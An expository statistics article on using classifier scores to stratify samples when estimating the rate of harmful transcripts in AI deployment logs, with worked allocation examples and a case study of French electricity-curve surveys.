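# Stratified sampling on a cheap classifier score to audit harmful outputs in AI deployment logs

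## Simple random and stratified samples of a deployment log

Stratified sampling is a way to estimate a property of a large population by dividing it into groups, drawing a random sample from each, and weighting the results by group size. Survey statisticians worked out most of its theory in the 1920s and 1930s, for censuses and household surveys. Companies that run AI services now face the same problem with text, because they want to know how much of it is harmful but store far more than people can read.

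The stored record of a service's conversations or agent runs over some period is its deployment log, and one conversation or run in the log is a transcript. A reviewer who reads a transcript gives it a label, 1 if it is harmful under a written policy and 0 if it is not. If the log holds N transcripts and y_i is the label that transcript i would get, the prevalence of harm is

p = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_N) / N.

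Reviewers cannot read all N transcripts, so the auditor can have only n of them labeled, perhaps a few thousand from a log of many millions. A classifier that takes little compute can give every transcript in the log a proxy score, which tends to be higher when the transcript is harmful. The score is too unreliable to replace the reviewers, but it may help the auditor decide which transcripts they should read. How many labels this saves depends on the variance of the estimate with and without the score.

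### The simple random sample

In a simple random sample every set of n transcripts is equally likely. The estimate p̂ is the share of the sampled transcripts that reviewers label harmful. Over repeated samples it averages out at p, and its variance is

p(1 − p) / n.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The exact variance also includes a factor of (N − n)/(N − 1), but people usually ignore it because it is very close to 1 when the log is much larger than the sample. A log of ten million transcripts therefore requires about as many labels as a log of a billion for the same margin of error.

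The rarer harmful transcripts are, the more labels an auditor needs for a useful estimate, because the standard error falls more slowly than the prevalence p. With 1,000 labels and a prevalence of 10%, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, which is tolerable. If the prevalence is 0.1%, the same number of labels gives a margin of 0.2 points, twice the prevalence, and there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no harmful transcripts.

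In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) calculated how many labels platforms need to report on their moderation under EU law. For a margin of error of one fifth of the prevalence p at 95% confidence, a platform needs 865 labels when p is 10%, 9,508 when it is 1%, and 95,941 when it is 0.1%. At two minutes a transcript, 95,941 labels take about 3,200 hours. At the same 0.1% prevalence, a margin of one twentieth of p requires more than 1.5 million labels.

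When the prevalence p is small, the standard error divided by p is roughly 1/√(np), where n is the sample size and np is the number of harmful transcripts the auditor expects to find. A 95% margin of error of one fifth of p therefore requires an expected count of about 96, however small p is. If one transcript in a thousand is harmful, the auditor has to read about 96,000 transcripts to expect that many.

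### Strata built from the score

To use the score, the auditor chooses one or more cut-offs and sorts the log into strata, for example one stratum for scores below 0.5 and one for the rest. Stratum h holds N_h transcripts, a share W_h = N_h/N of the log, and the auditor knows this share exactly because every transcript has a score. Call the prevalence inside the stratum p_h. The auditor draws a simple random sample of n_h transcripts from each stratum, sends them to reviewers, and computes the harmful share p̂_h in each. The stratified estimate is the weighted sum

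p̂_st = Σ W_h p̂_h.

The same estimate can also be computed from sampling weights. A transcript's sampling weight, N_h/n_h, is the number of transcripts in the log that it represents. Suppose a log of one million has 100,000 transcripts in its high-score stratum and 900,000 in its low-score stratum, and the auditor labels 40 transcripts from the first and 160 from the second. Each high-score transcript in the sample then represents 2,500 in the log, and each low-score one represents 5,625. Adding the weights of the harmful transcripts in the sample and dividing by N gives p̂_st.

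Some systems don't use strata and instead give each item its own chance of selection, which rises with its score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a daily measurement on a content platform. An item with selection probability p_j gets a weight proportional to 1/p_j, so higher-scoring items each count less in the estimate.

### Why a bad score does not bias the estimate

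An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. Cochran (1977) proves in *Sampling Techniques* that the stratified estimate p̂_st is unbiased. The sample within each stratum is random, so the average of p̂_h is p_h. The average of the weighted sum is therefore Σ W_h p_h, which is the total number of harmful transcripts divided by N, or p. This proof doesn't depend on the accuracy of the score. If the classifier assigned transcripts to strata at random, p̂_st would still be unbiased, though the auditor would gain nothing by stratifying. Wei and colleagues reach the same conclusion about classifiers that are inaccurate or unfair to some group of users. These faults can make the estimate less efficient but cannot bias it, because a person makes the final decision on every sampled item.

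The proof holds only under a few conditions. Every transcript must belong to exactly one stratum, even if the classifier failed to score it. YouTube puts videos without a score in a separate stratum, according to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned. The auditor must also label some transcripts from every stratum, however harmless the stratum looks, and should fix the number of labels per stratum before seeing any labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a pilot sample to steer later labelling can introduce bias if the pilot labels are then pooled with the rest in the final estimate.

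Averaging the scores themselves has no such protection. In a log where p is 0.1%, a classifier that flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones would flag 1.08% of the log, almost eleven times the true prevalence. A larger log would not reduce this error. An auditor who knew both error rates on this log could correct for them, but rates measured on other data may not apply. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), a study of Reddit comments, encountered this problem when estimating a separate rate for each community, because a classifier that errs more often on one community's comments than on another's would bias the estimates. The study used human judgements from within score strata.

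Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued against purposive selection, in which statisticians picked districts whose known characteristics matched the country's and then inferred the unknown ones by assuming a straight-line relation. Two Italian statisticians had chosen 29 of 214 districts in this way. Neyman plotted the Italian districts' income against their birth rate, one of the known characteristics, and the line was far from straight. The validity of the stratified estimate, by contrast, "does not depend upon any arbitrary hypothesis concerning the sampled population". An auditor who averages classifier scores makes the kind of assumption Neyman objected to, while one who stratifies on them uses the same information and risks only some loss of efficiency.

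### What each allocation removes from the variance

Because the samples in different strata are independent, their variances add. Again ignoring the correction for a finite log,

Var(p̂_st) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h.

The auditor controls the n_h. Under proportional allocation each stratum gets a share of the labels equal to its share of the log, n_h = n W_h, and the variance becomes

Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) / n.

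To compare this with a simple random sample, split the total variance of the labels into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h (p_h − p)² + Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h).

The first sum is the between-strata part, which is large when the strata have very different prevalences. The second is the within-strata part, the variation that remains among transcripts in the same stratum. A simple random sample pays for both. Some of its error comes from drawing too many or too few high-score transcripts by luck, and proportional allocation removes exactly this error, since it fixes those numbers in advance. What remains is the within-strata part. PEAS's *Sample Stratification*, a guide for people who analyse surveys, concludes that proportional stratification can never increase the standard error. (There is a technical exception for samples drawn without replacement from strata with nearly equal rates, and it is negligible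 in a large log.)

Optimal allocation goes further. Write σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) for the standard deviation of the labels in stratum h. The variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h σ_h, and it is then

(Σ W_h σ_h)² / n.

Optimal allocation removes the between-strata part of the variance and some of the within-strata part. The within-strata reduction equals Σ W_h (σ_h − σ̄)², where σ̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. If all strata are equally variable, this reduction is zero and optimal allocation is the same as proportional allocation. The rule is usually named after Neyman, although Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, note that the Russian statistician Tchouproff found it first. When labels cost more in some strata than in others, for example because high-score transcripts need a specialist, Cochran divides each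 stratum's share by the square root of its cost per label.

The efficiency gain of a design is the variance of the simple random estimate divided by the variance of the design's estimate, at the same number of labels. A gain of 2 means that a simple random sample would need twice as many labels to reach the same variance. The margin of error shrinks only by a factor of the square root of the gain.

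### An example with a common outcome

Barnett illustrates the two allocations with a poll of 200 people. One group makes up 10% of the population, and 50% of its members support a policy. Support is 5% among everyone else, and so 9.5% overall. In an audit, the small group would be the high-score stratum and the supporters would be the harmful transcripts. The first three rows below use Barnett's splits and margins, and the last two apply the same formulas to splits that assign more labels to the small group.

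| Design | Labels in the 10% group | Labels in the 90% group | 95% margin, points | Efficiency gain | Harmful transcripts expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20 | about 180 | 4.1 | 1 | 19 |
| Proportional | 20 | 180 | 3.6 | 1.27 | 19 |
| Close to optimal | 40 | 160 | 3.4 | 1.42 | 28 |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 1.05 | 55 |
| Three quarters in the small group | 150 | 50 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 78 |

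The total variance of a label here is 0.0860, with 0.0182 between the groups and 0.0678 within them. Proportional allocation removes the between-group variance, about a fifth of the total. Optimal allocation removes another 0.0072. These gains are modest for a grouping that separates a 50% rate from a 5% rate. A simple random sample would need 284 labels to match optimal allocation with 200. The weights also matter. In the third row, 28 of 200 labels are harmful on average, so reporting the raw share would give 14% when the true rate is 9.5%.

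The equal split loses most of the gain, and the last design is nearly twice as bad as no stratification. Fifty labels are too few to measure the large group's 5% rate well, and that group contributes 4.5 of the 9.5 percentage points, almost half of all the harmful transcripts. Neyman saw the same problem in a survey of Polish workers. A stratum where 5% are workers may contain as many workers in total as one where 60% are, or more, although it seems natural to neglect it. Neyman also warned that wrongly adjusting the sample sizes can give a larger variance than proportional sampling, and considered proportional sampling the best general advice.

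The warning applies to AI scores because optimal allocation requires the within-stratum standard deviations σ_h, which are unknown before labelling. An auditor can estimate them from earlier audits or a pilot sample, or infer them from the scores. Liu and colleagues tested inferring them from the scores on 19 question-answering systems, with 1,000 answers and 250 human labels per system. Each label recorded whether the cited evidence supported the answer. Compared with proportional allocation in the same strata, allocating labels by the uncertainty that the scores implied lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% in the worst case. In that case, the top stratum had scores close to 1, which implied almost no uncertainty, so its labels were cut from 25 to five. Human labellers judged only 77% of its answers to be supported. Supported answers are common,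 so these figures do not carry over to rare harm, but the same problem could occur if a classifier gives scores close to 0 to transcripts that are harmful more often than those scores imply.

### Measuring a rate and finding cases

The last column of the table is relevant to a different task, which is finding as many harmful transcripts as possible, to remove them or to train a better classifier. An auditor with this aim should use all 200 labels on the high-score stratum and would expect to find 100 harmful transcripts, but that sample would provide no information about the other 90% of the log. This aim differs most from estimating prevalence in a stratum where every transcript is harmful. That stratum is the best place to find cases, but a handful of labels is enough to estimate its prevalence because there is no variation to measure.

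A sample designed to estimate the rate of harmful outputs can unintentionally become better suited to finding them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a platform system in which an adjustable exponent controls how much the score affects an item's chance of selection. Raising the exponent brings in more violating items, but when a few items have very high scores, it also reduces the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. A rising count of harmful transcripts in the sample is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is improving. Conversely, a good estimate of the rate cannot identify which unsampled views are in violation, as Barnett says of YouTube's measurement.

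### Using the score after the sample is drawn

An auditor who already has a simple random sample can still use the score through post-stratification, which sorts the labelled transcripts into score strata and reweights them to the known shares W_h. The estimate is again Σ W_h p̂_h. This recovers nearly all the benefit of proportional allocation. In the poll of 200, the variance is about 1.7% higher than under proportional allocation because the number of labels in each stratum is still random. Post-stratification cannot recover the additional gain from optimal allocation, which requires labelling different transcripts.

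An auditor can also apply score correction, the idea behind prediction-powered inference, after the sampled transcripts are labeled. If the sample has a higher average score than the full log, the auditor lowers the estimate by some multiple of the difference. Score correction and stratification use the same scores, so their gains in precision overlap, and the auditor cannot multiply them to get the combined gain.

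These formulas all hold for numerical quantities too, with the variance of the quantity in each stratum replacing p_h(1 − p_h), and the gains can be much larger. Cochran estimates the total 1930 population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24, using their 1920 sizes to put the 16 largest into one stratum. Proportional allocation gives an efficiency gain of 3.0. Taking 12 cities from each stratum gives 5.1, because the large cities differ from one another far more than the small ones do. For quantities more complicated than a total or a mean, survey statisticians apply the same reasoning to a linearised variable, which is each unit's first-order influence on the quantity being estimated. A yes-or-no label has no unusually large values, since each harmful transcript counts as 1. When harm is rare, the gain depends heavily on how many harmful transcripts the classifier puts in the low-score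 stratum.

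## A survey of electricity curves stratified on a linearised variable

Survey theory predicts a gain from any informative proxy, but its size depends on the data. Chaouch and Goga (2012), in *Using complex surveys to estimate the L1-median of a functional variable*, measured the gain on the electricity consumption of 18,902 French companies. With samples of 2,000 companies, stratifying on the previous week's data cut the average error by more than half. They estimated a curve, not a rate, so an auditor of AI transcripts can't assume the same gain. The study is still a useful test because the researchers knew the true curve and tried most of the designs described above on the same population.

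### Why a utility wants a median curve

Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity company, keeps a typical consumption curve, or load profile, for each class of customer. Its engineers use these profiles to plan the distribution network. New customers have no consumption history, so EDF assigns each one to a class and assumes that class's profile.

EDF's profiles were averages, taken separately at each point in time. A single company with very high consumption can pull an average far from what most customers use. A median is more robust, because at least half the data must be corrupted to move it arbitrarily far. Chaouch and Goga therefore proposed a median profile alongside the mean.

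The reason for sampling was the volume of data. EDF planned to install more than 30 million smart meters, and Chaouch and Goga put one year of ten-minute readings from residential customers at about 100 terabytes. *Conditional bias robust estimation of the total of curve data by sampling* (Cardot, De Moliner and Goga, 2018) adds limited bandwidth and customers' privacy as reasons to collect only some of the curves. An auditor of transcripts has the same sampling problem, but the constraint is reviewers' time.

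### The L1-median

The median of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest total distance to all of them, and the median of a set of curves can be defined the same way. The more familiar definition, the value with half the numbers on each side, doesn't work for curves because they have no natural order.

Let Y_k(t) be the consumption of company k at time t. The distance ‖Y_k − y‖ between two curves is the square root of the integral of their squared difference. The L1-median is the curve m that minimises the summed distance to all N curves,

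‖Y_1 − y‖ + ‖Y_2 − y‖ + … + ‖Y_N − y‖.

If the N curves were customers' locations on a map, m would be the warehouse site that minimises the total straight-line distance to them. The curve m is unique unless all the data lie on a single straight line.

A simpler alternative is to take the ordinary median of all companies at each half-hour separately. Chaouch and Goga preferred the L1-median because it treats each curve as a whole. If an analyst has data for a working week and then adds the Christmas week, the half-hour medians for the working week stay the same, but the L1-median for that week changes because the distances now depend on both weeks.

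The L1-median m does not change if a company's curve moves further away from it in the same direction. A company's influence on the median therefore depends on the direction of its curve from m, and hardly on the distance.

### Deriving the linearised variable

The stratified estimate of a prevalence is a weighted sum of labels, so its variance follows directly from the variances within the strata. The median of a sample of curves is instead the solution of an equation that contains the sampling weights, and no direct formula gives its variance.

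The usual remedy is to find an artificial variable, called the linearised variable, whose estimated total has almost the same error as the complicated estimate. *Variance estimation for complex statistics and estimators* (Deville, 1999) gives general rules for finding it, based on how fast a quantity changes when one unit gains a little extra weight. Chaouch and Goga applied this method to curves. An ordinary first-order expansion gives the same answer.

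At the minimum, the derivative of the summed distance is zero. This gives the estimating equation for the true median, where the sum runs over the whole population U:

Σ_U (Y_k − m)/‖Y_k − m‖ = 0.

Each term has length 1 and points from m towards one company's curve, and at the median all these directions cancel. The estimate m̂ solves the same equation on the sample s, with each company counted according to its sampling weight w_k:

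Σ_s w_k (Y_k − m̂)/‖Y_k − m̂‖ = 0.

If someone moves the candidate curve away from m by a small amount d, the population sum changes by approximately −Γd. The operator Γ is

Γ = Σ_U (1/‖Y_k − m‖) (I − P_k).

Here I leaves a curve unchanged, and P_k keeps only the part that lies along the line from m to Y_k. The formula subtracts P_k because a step straight towards Y_k does not change the direction in which Y_k lies. It divides by distance because a sideways step changes the direction of a nearby curve more than that of a distant one. With 336 readings per company, Γ is a 336-by-336 matrix.

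In a sample, the weighted directions at the true median m do not cancel exactly, and m̂ sits wherever the balance returns. The shift from m to m̂ must therefore satisfy

Γ(m̂ − m) ≈ Σ_s w_k (Y_k − m)/‖Y_k − m‖.

Applying the inverse of Γ to both sides isolates the error. It also shows what each company contributes to it, which is the linearised variable:

u_k = Γ⁻¹((Y_k − m)/‖Y_k − m‖).

The error of the estimated median is then

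m̂ − m ≈ Σ_s w_k u_k − Σ_U u_k.

The first sum estimates the population total of u from a weighted sample, and the second is that total, which is zero by the estimating equation. The error of the median is therefore approximately the error of an estimated total, for which survey statisticians have had variance formulas since the 1930s. The error in this approximation shrinks faster than 1/√n as the sample grows.

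For a stratified sample, the variance of m̂ at time t is approximately

Σ N_h² (1/n_h − 1/N_h) S_h²(t),

where S_h²(t) is the variance of u at that time among the companies in stratum h. Consumption itself does not appear in this formula. Good strata for the median consist of companies with similar u, and grouping companies by consumption helps only to the extent that it also groups them by u.

In Deville's examples for single numbers, the linearised variable for a mean is (y_k − ȳ)/N, where ȳ is the population mean, so units with similar values have similar influence. A prevalence is the mean of the labels, so its linearised variable is the label, shifted and rescaled. For an ordinary median, however, the linearised variable takes only two values, one for units below the median and another for units above it. A company that consumes twice the median therefore has the same influence as one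 that consumes a thousand times the median. A stratum containing only very large companies would contribute no variance to the estimated median, although it might contribute most of the variance of the estimated mean.

### The design of the experiment

The meters recorded consumption every half-hour for two weeks. Chaouch and Goga estimated the median curve of the second week, which consists of 336 readings, and used the first week as the proxy. They drew 500 samples of 2,000 companies under each design. For each sample, they averaged the absolute difference between the estimated and true median over the 336 readings.

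They could not stratify on the second week's u, because u depends on the median they were trying to estimate. They had the first week's curves for every company, so they calculated that week's median and each company's u. They then used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the companies into four strata with similar u.

For comparison, they also used the strata from *Horvitz-Thompson estimators for functional data* (Cardot and Josserand, 2011), which had divided the same companies into four equal groups by their peak consumption in the first week. The optimal allocation for these strata minimises the variance of the mean curve.

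| | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Stratum 3 | Stratum 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strata built on u:** companies | 6,767 | 2,420 | 2,503 | 7,212 |
| Proportional sample | 716 | 256 | 265 | 763 |
| Optimal sample for the median | 525 | 395 | 428 | 652 |
| **Strata built on consumption:** companies | 4,725 | 4,726 | 4,725 | 4,726 |
| Proportional sample | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Optimal sample for the mean | 126 | 212 | 333 | 1,329 |

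The comparison included three more designs. Systematic sampling took companies at regular intervals from a list ordered by their average consumption in the first week. Proportional-to-size sampling gave each company a chance of selection proportional to that average. The third design was a simple random sample, post-stratified on the u strata.

### Results for the median curve

The last column of the table below is the squared ratio of the simple random sample's mean absolute error to each design's. This approximates the efficiency gain, since the mean absolute error is proportional to the standard error when the errors are roughly normal.

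| Design | Strata | Mean error | Approximate efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | none | 2.531 | 1 |
| Systematic | none | 2.625 | 0.93 |
| Proportional | u | 1.060 | 5.7 |
| Optimal for the median | u | 1.000 | 6.4 |
| Post-stratified | u | 1.041 | 5.9 |
| Proportional | consumption | 1.737 | 2.1 |
| Optimal for the mean | consumption | 2.294 | 1.2 |
| Proportional-to-size | none | 7.141 | 0.13 |

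Proportional allocation over the u strata reduced the error by 58%. The improvement was also consistent across samples. Three quarters of the proportional samples had an error below 1.234, while three quarters of the simple random samples had one above 1.322. To match the proportional design, a simple random sample would have needed about 7,600 companies. (The number is less than 5.7 times 2,000 because 7,600 companies are already 40% of this population, and the finite-population correction is no longer negligible.)

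Nearly all of this gain came from the strata and very little from the allocation. Moving from simple random to proportional sampling lowered the mean error by 1.471, and optimal allocation lowered it by another 0.060. Optimal allocation gains nothing when all strata are equally variable. The same is true when estimating a prevalence, and *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) derives this condition for a wider class of estimates. In the electricity data, the strata differed too little in variability for optimal allocation to help much. Its sampling rates imply that u was only about 2.2 times as spread out in the most variable stratum as in the least variable one. With these spreads, the variance formula predicts a 6–7% lower error for optimal allocation, and the experiment found 6%.

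The choice of stratifying variable mattered far more. Under proportional allocation, the efficiency gain was 5.7 with strata built on u and 2.1 with strata built on consumption, although both sets of strata used the first week's data from the same meters and both designs sampled the same fraction of every stratum.

Systematic sampling, which takes companies at regular intervals from a list ordered by consumption, did no better than simple random sampling. This is surprising because it should act like fine stratification on consumption. Chaouch and Goga do not explain the result. One possible reason is that a fixed interval of about nine on a list of 18,902 companies allows only about nine different samples, so 500 repetitions cannot average out an unlucky ordering.

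### The same designs for the mean curve

With the consumption strata, the median curve's error was 1.737 under proportional allocation and 2.294 under the allocation that was optimal for the mean curve. Switching to the latter removed about 70% of the error reduction that proportional allocation had achieved. Cardot and Josserand had already shown that this allocation works well for the mean curve. In 1,000 samples of 2,000 companies, the average error of the mean curve was 4.46 with simple random sampling, 3.48 with proportional allocation and 2.43 with optimal allocation. The efficiency gains over simple random sampling were about 1.6 for proportional allocation and 3.4 for optimal allocation.

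A large part of the gain for the mean therefore came from the allocation. Consumption is very skewed, and the optimal sample sizes imply that it was more than ten times as spread out in the top stratum as in the bottom one. Putting two thirds of the sample in the top stratum measures the large consumers well, as in Cochran's example of the American cities, but they have no special influence on the median. That allocation leaves only 545 companies for the two middle strata, compared with 1,000 in the proportional sample, and those strata probably contain many of the companies that could fall on either side of the median.

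Lardin-Puech, Cardot and Goga (2014), in *Analysing large datasets of functional data*, later estimated both curves from the same meters. They took 500 samples per design and used only the consumption strata.

| Design | Mean error, mean curve | Mean error, median curve |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 4.624 | 2.697 |
| Proportional, consumption strata | 3.731 | 1.632 |
| Optimal for the mean, consumption strata | 2.507 | 2.263 |
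| Proportional-to-size | 1.816 | 7.263 |
| Proportional-to-size, smoothed weights | not reported | 1.947 |

The ranking of the designs depends on the target. Proportional-to-size sampling was the best design for the mean curve and by far the worst for the median. For simple random sampling and the median curve, the error was 2.697 here and 2.531 in the earlier study, which gives an idea of the noise in these experiments. Efficiency gains calculated from 500 samples could easily be off by a tenth or more.

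Chaouch and Goga suspected that numerical problems made proportional-to-size sampling fail, but Lardin-Puech and colleagues give a statistical explanation. For the mean, a company's influence grows roughly in line with its size. A company twice as large is twice as likely to be sampled and gets half the weight, so every sampled company contributes about the same amount and the total varies little. For the median, a small company has about as much influence as a large one. When one of the smallest companies is sampled, its influence is ordinary but its weight is very large, so the estimate jumps. The error was as large as that of a simple random sample of fewer than 300 companies. Smoothing the weights with a flexible model of how u depends on the chance of selection reduced the error from 7.263 to 1.947.

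### Samples that serve several purposes

Medical researchers face the same choice of target when they decide which patient records to check by hand. A hospital database covers every patient but contains errors, and manual review is accurate but slow. *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling* (Lumley and Chen, 2022) describes a study of obesity and asthma in 10,335 children, in which reviewers audited 996 records in six waves. The researchers used the first 500 or so records to learn how variable each stratum was, then adjusted the allocation as more results came in.

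In such studies the target is usually a regression coefficient, which measures how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease. Optimal allocation works as before, but uses the standard deviation of the coefficient's linearised variable in each stratum. Lumley and Chen apply this to a rare disease, where the database records who has the disease but researchers must pay to measure the exposure. If a share p of people have the disease, the linearised variable's standard deviation is about 1/p times as large among the sick as among the healthy. The healthy group is about 1/p times as large as the sick group, so the two factors cancel and each group should get half of the sample. If the researchers instead wanted the average exposure in the whole population, and exposure varied equally in both groups, almost the entire sample should come from the healthy.

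One audit often has to estimate several quantities. The researchers in the childhood study assigned 75% of their sample to the obesity question and the rest to asthma. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters*, doubt that this was the best division. They propose minimising a weighted sum of all the variances at once. Stratum h then gets a sample proportional to

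N_h √(a_1 σ_1h² + a_2 σ_2h² + …),

where σ_jh is the standard deviation of the linearised variable for quantity j in that stratum, and a_j is the importance the researchers attach to that quantity. In their simulations, this usually did better than dividing the sample into separately optimised parts. An auditor who wants the prevalence of several kinds of harm from one set of labels could use the same formula, with one standard deviation for each kind.

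Chaouch and Goga recommended the simpler proportional allocation for surveys with several purposes. Proportional allocation was never the best stratified option in their experiment or in the later one when the allocation matched the target, but it improved on simple random sampling in every comparison.

### Post-stratification

The experiment also confirmed that post-stratification does about as well as proportional allocation. When the researchers sorted simple random samples into the four u strata afterwards, the mean error was 1.041, compared with 1.060 for the proportional samples, a negligible difference. Post-stratification fails if any stratum contains no sampled companies. Chaouch and Goga repeat a standard recommendation to merge small groups until each has at least 20 sampled units.

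Post-stratification has the advantage that the sample is not tied to one target quantity. Strata built on the median's u may be poor strata for other quantities, whereas an analyst can regroup a simple random sample differently for each one. In this experiment, optimal allocation would have reduced the variance by only about another 8%.

Other work has found the same pattern for continuous measurements. *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* (2021) examines samples that researchers reweight afterwards with a proxy. A good proxy predicts most of the linearised variable, and the remaining errors have roughly the same spread everywhere. The optimal design is then close to proportional stratification or even to a simple random sample. There is less reason to expect this for yes-or-no outcomes. Lumley and Chen report that for logistic regression, which models such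 outcomes, reweighting hardly changes the optimal design. If that design is far from proportional, an analyst who starts with a simple random sample may lose much more than 8%.

### Margins of error

An analyst needs to estimate the size of the error as well as reduce it. Chaouch and Goga estimated the variance of the median curve from each sample and compared it with the variance given by their formula. The average gap was 0.599 for simple random samples and 0.068 for proportional ones. Most of this ninefold reduction occurred because the variance itself was almost six times smaller. Relative to the variance, the gap shrank by a factor of about 1.5.

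Cardot and Josserand tested how often their 95% confidence bands contained the entire true mean curve. The bands did so in 93.8% of simple random samples, but in only 88.7% of stratified samples with proportional allocation and 88.1% of those with optimal allocation, so the stratified designs appeared somewhat more precise than they were. Cardot, Dessertaine and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of different sample designs and construction of confidence bands*, largely fixed this by simulating the likely errors instead of using a formula for extreme cases. With 15,069 meters and samples of 1,500, their 95% bands for stratified samples contained the entire curve about 94% of the time and were less than half as wide as the bands for simple random samples.

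### Conditions that favoured stratification

The proxy in these experiments was unusually good because it was the same measurement, taken from the same meter one week earlier. The researchers had it for every company, so they could calculate the linearised variable exactly for that week. A classifier score, by contrast, only estimates a label that no reviewer has yet given.

Such a proxy also defeats part of the purpose of sampling, because every meter has to send a full week of readings before the company can choose which meters to read. Chaouch and Goga acknowledge that this may be too expensive, or impossible for confidentiality reasons. They suggest using the power level in each customer's contract instead, but they did not test it.

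Cardot, Dessertaine and colleagues tested a simpler proxy for estimating the mean curve. They built ten strata from the meters' full curves for the previous week and another ten from a single number, each meter's average consumption that week. The average squared error was 40.53 with simple random sampling, 5.78 with the curve-based strata and 6.49 with the single-number strata, both under optimal allocation, so the efficiency gains were 7.0 and 6.2. Using the single number only to correct the estimate from a simple random sample still gave a gain of 4.9. These results are encouraging for classifier scores, which are also single numbers, but consumption at any moment was almost proportional to the previous week's average, and few classifiers track harm that closely. Both sets of strata also included one for the ten largest consumers, all of which were in every sample. Yes-or-no labels have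 no unusually large values, so auditors can't reduce error this way.

The experiments also involved nothing rare. The smallest u stratum held 2,420 companies, about 13% of the population, and even proportional allocation sampled 256 of them. Every sampled company contributed information about the curve, whereas almost every label in a simple random sample is 0 when harm is rare.

The companies also changed little from one week to the next. Cardot, De Moliner and Goga warn that a few misclassified units, or units whose consumption suddenly changes, can make a stratum much less uniform and the variance large. Such a unit raises the variance most when it has a large sampling weight. Under the allocation that was optimal for the mean, each sampled company in the lowest consumption stratum represented 37.5 companies, compared with 3.6 in the highest. A factory that was closed in the first week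 and running at full power in the second would be in the lowest stratum, so it would count about four times as much as in a simple random sample. The equivalent in an audit is a harmful transcript with a low score. Lardin-Puech and colleagues add that strata that are uniform at the start of a long study may not stay uniform.

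## How much a score can save when harm is rare

The best strata in the electricity survey grouped companies by the previous week's linearised variable u, and most of the gain came from grouping them this way. An auditor can group transcripts by a harm score instead. But when harm is rare, grouping alone saves almost nothing, and most of the gain comes from labelling high-score transcripts at a much higher rate than the rest.

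### The score as a stand-in for the linearised variable

By Deville's formula for a mean, the linearised variable of a prevalence p is

u_k = (y_k − p)/N,

where y_k is the label of transcript k and N is the size of the log. It takes only two values. Consider a log of 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are harmful, so that p is 0.1%. Then u is 0.999/N for a harmful transcript and −0.001/N for a harmless one. One harmful transcript has as much influence on the estimate as 999 harmless ones, in the opposite direction.

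Perfect strata would put every harmful transcript in one stratum and every harmless one in the other. u would be constant within each stratum, so the estimate would have no sampling error. Building these strata requires knowing the labels, so the auditor has to stratify on the score, the best available guess at them.

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of the 1,000,000 transcripts in a log as high-scoring, and 800 of these are harmful. Another 200 harmful transcripts are among the 990,000 unflagged ones. The prevalence of harm is 8% in the flagged stratum and 0.02% in the unflagged stratum, a ratio of about 400. The auditor can label 10,000 transcripts. The calculations below all use this log, ignore finite-population corrections, and assume that reviewers label every transcript correctly.

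### Dividing 10,000 labels between the strata

If 0.1% of transcripts are harmful, a simple random sample of 10,000 contains ten harmful transcripts on average. The estimated harm rate then has a relative standard error (the standard error divided by the true rate) of 32%.

Proportional allocation assigns 100 labels to the flagged stratum and 9,900 to the unflagged one. The variance of a single label falls from 0.000999 to

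0.01 × 0.0736 + 0.99 × 0.000202 = 0.000936,

an efficiency gain of 1.07. A simple random sample already contains about 100 flagged transcripts, and fixing that number at exactly 100 helps little. Most of the error comes from how many of those 100 happen to be harmful, which could easily be five or eleven instead of the expected eight.

When harm is rare and the sample has two strata, the gain from proportional allocation is approximately 1/(1 − ab), where a is the share of all harm that the classifier flags and b is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful. Here ab is 0.8 × 0.08, or 6.4%, so the gain is about 1.07. A gain of 2 would require ab to be 50%, which means about 63% of flagged transcripts would have to be harmful if the classifier still flagged 80% of the harm.

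Post-stratification also gives a gain of only about 1.07, because a simple random sample still includes only about 100 flagged transcripts.

Optimal allocation changes which transcripts reviewers read. The standard deviation of the labels is 0.271 in the flagged stratum and 0.0142 in the unflagged one. Multiplied by the stratum shares, these become 0.00271 and 0.01407, so the flagged stratum gets 16% of the labels, or 1,616. The variance is

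(0.00271 + 0.01407)²/n = 0.000282/n.

The stratified sample has a relative standard error of 17%. A simple random sample would need about 35,000 labels, 3.5 times as many, to match that.

| Allocation | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Harmful transcripts expected | Relative standard error | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 100 | about 9,900 | 10 | 32% | 1 |
| Proportional | 100 | 9,900 | 10 | 31% | 1.07 |
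| Optimal | 1,616 | 8,384 | 131 | 17% | 3.5 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 401 | 20% | 2.4 |
| In proportion to harm | 8,000 | 2,000 | 640 | 32% | 1.00 |
| Mostly flagged | 9,000 | 1,000 | 720 | 45% | 0.50 |

Any number of flagged labels between 1,000 and 3,000 gives a gain of at least 3.2, so the auditor does not need to find the exact optimum.

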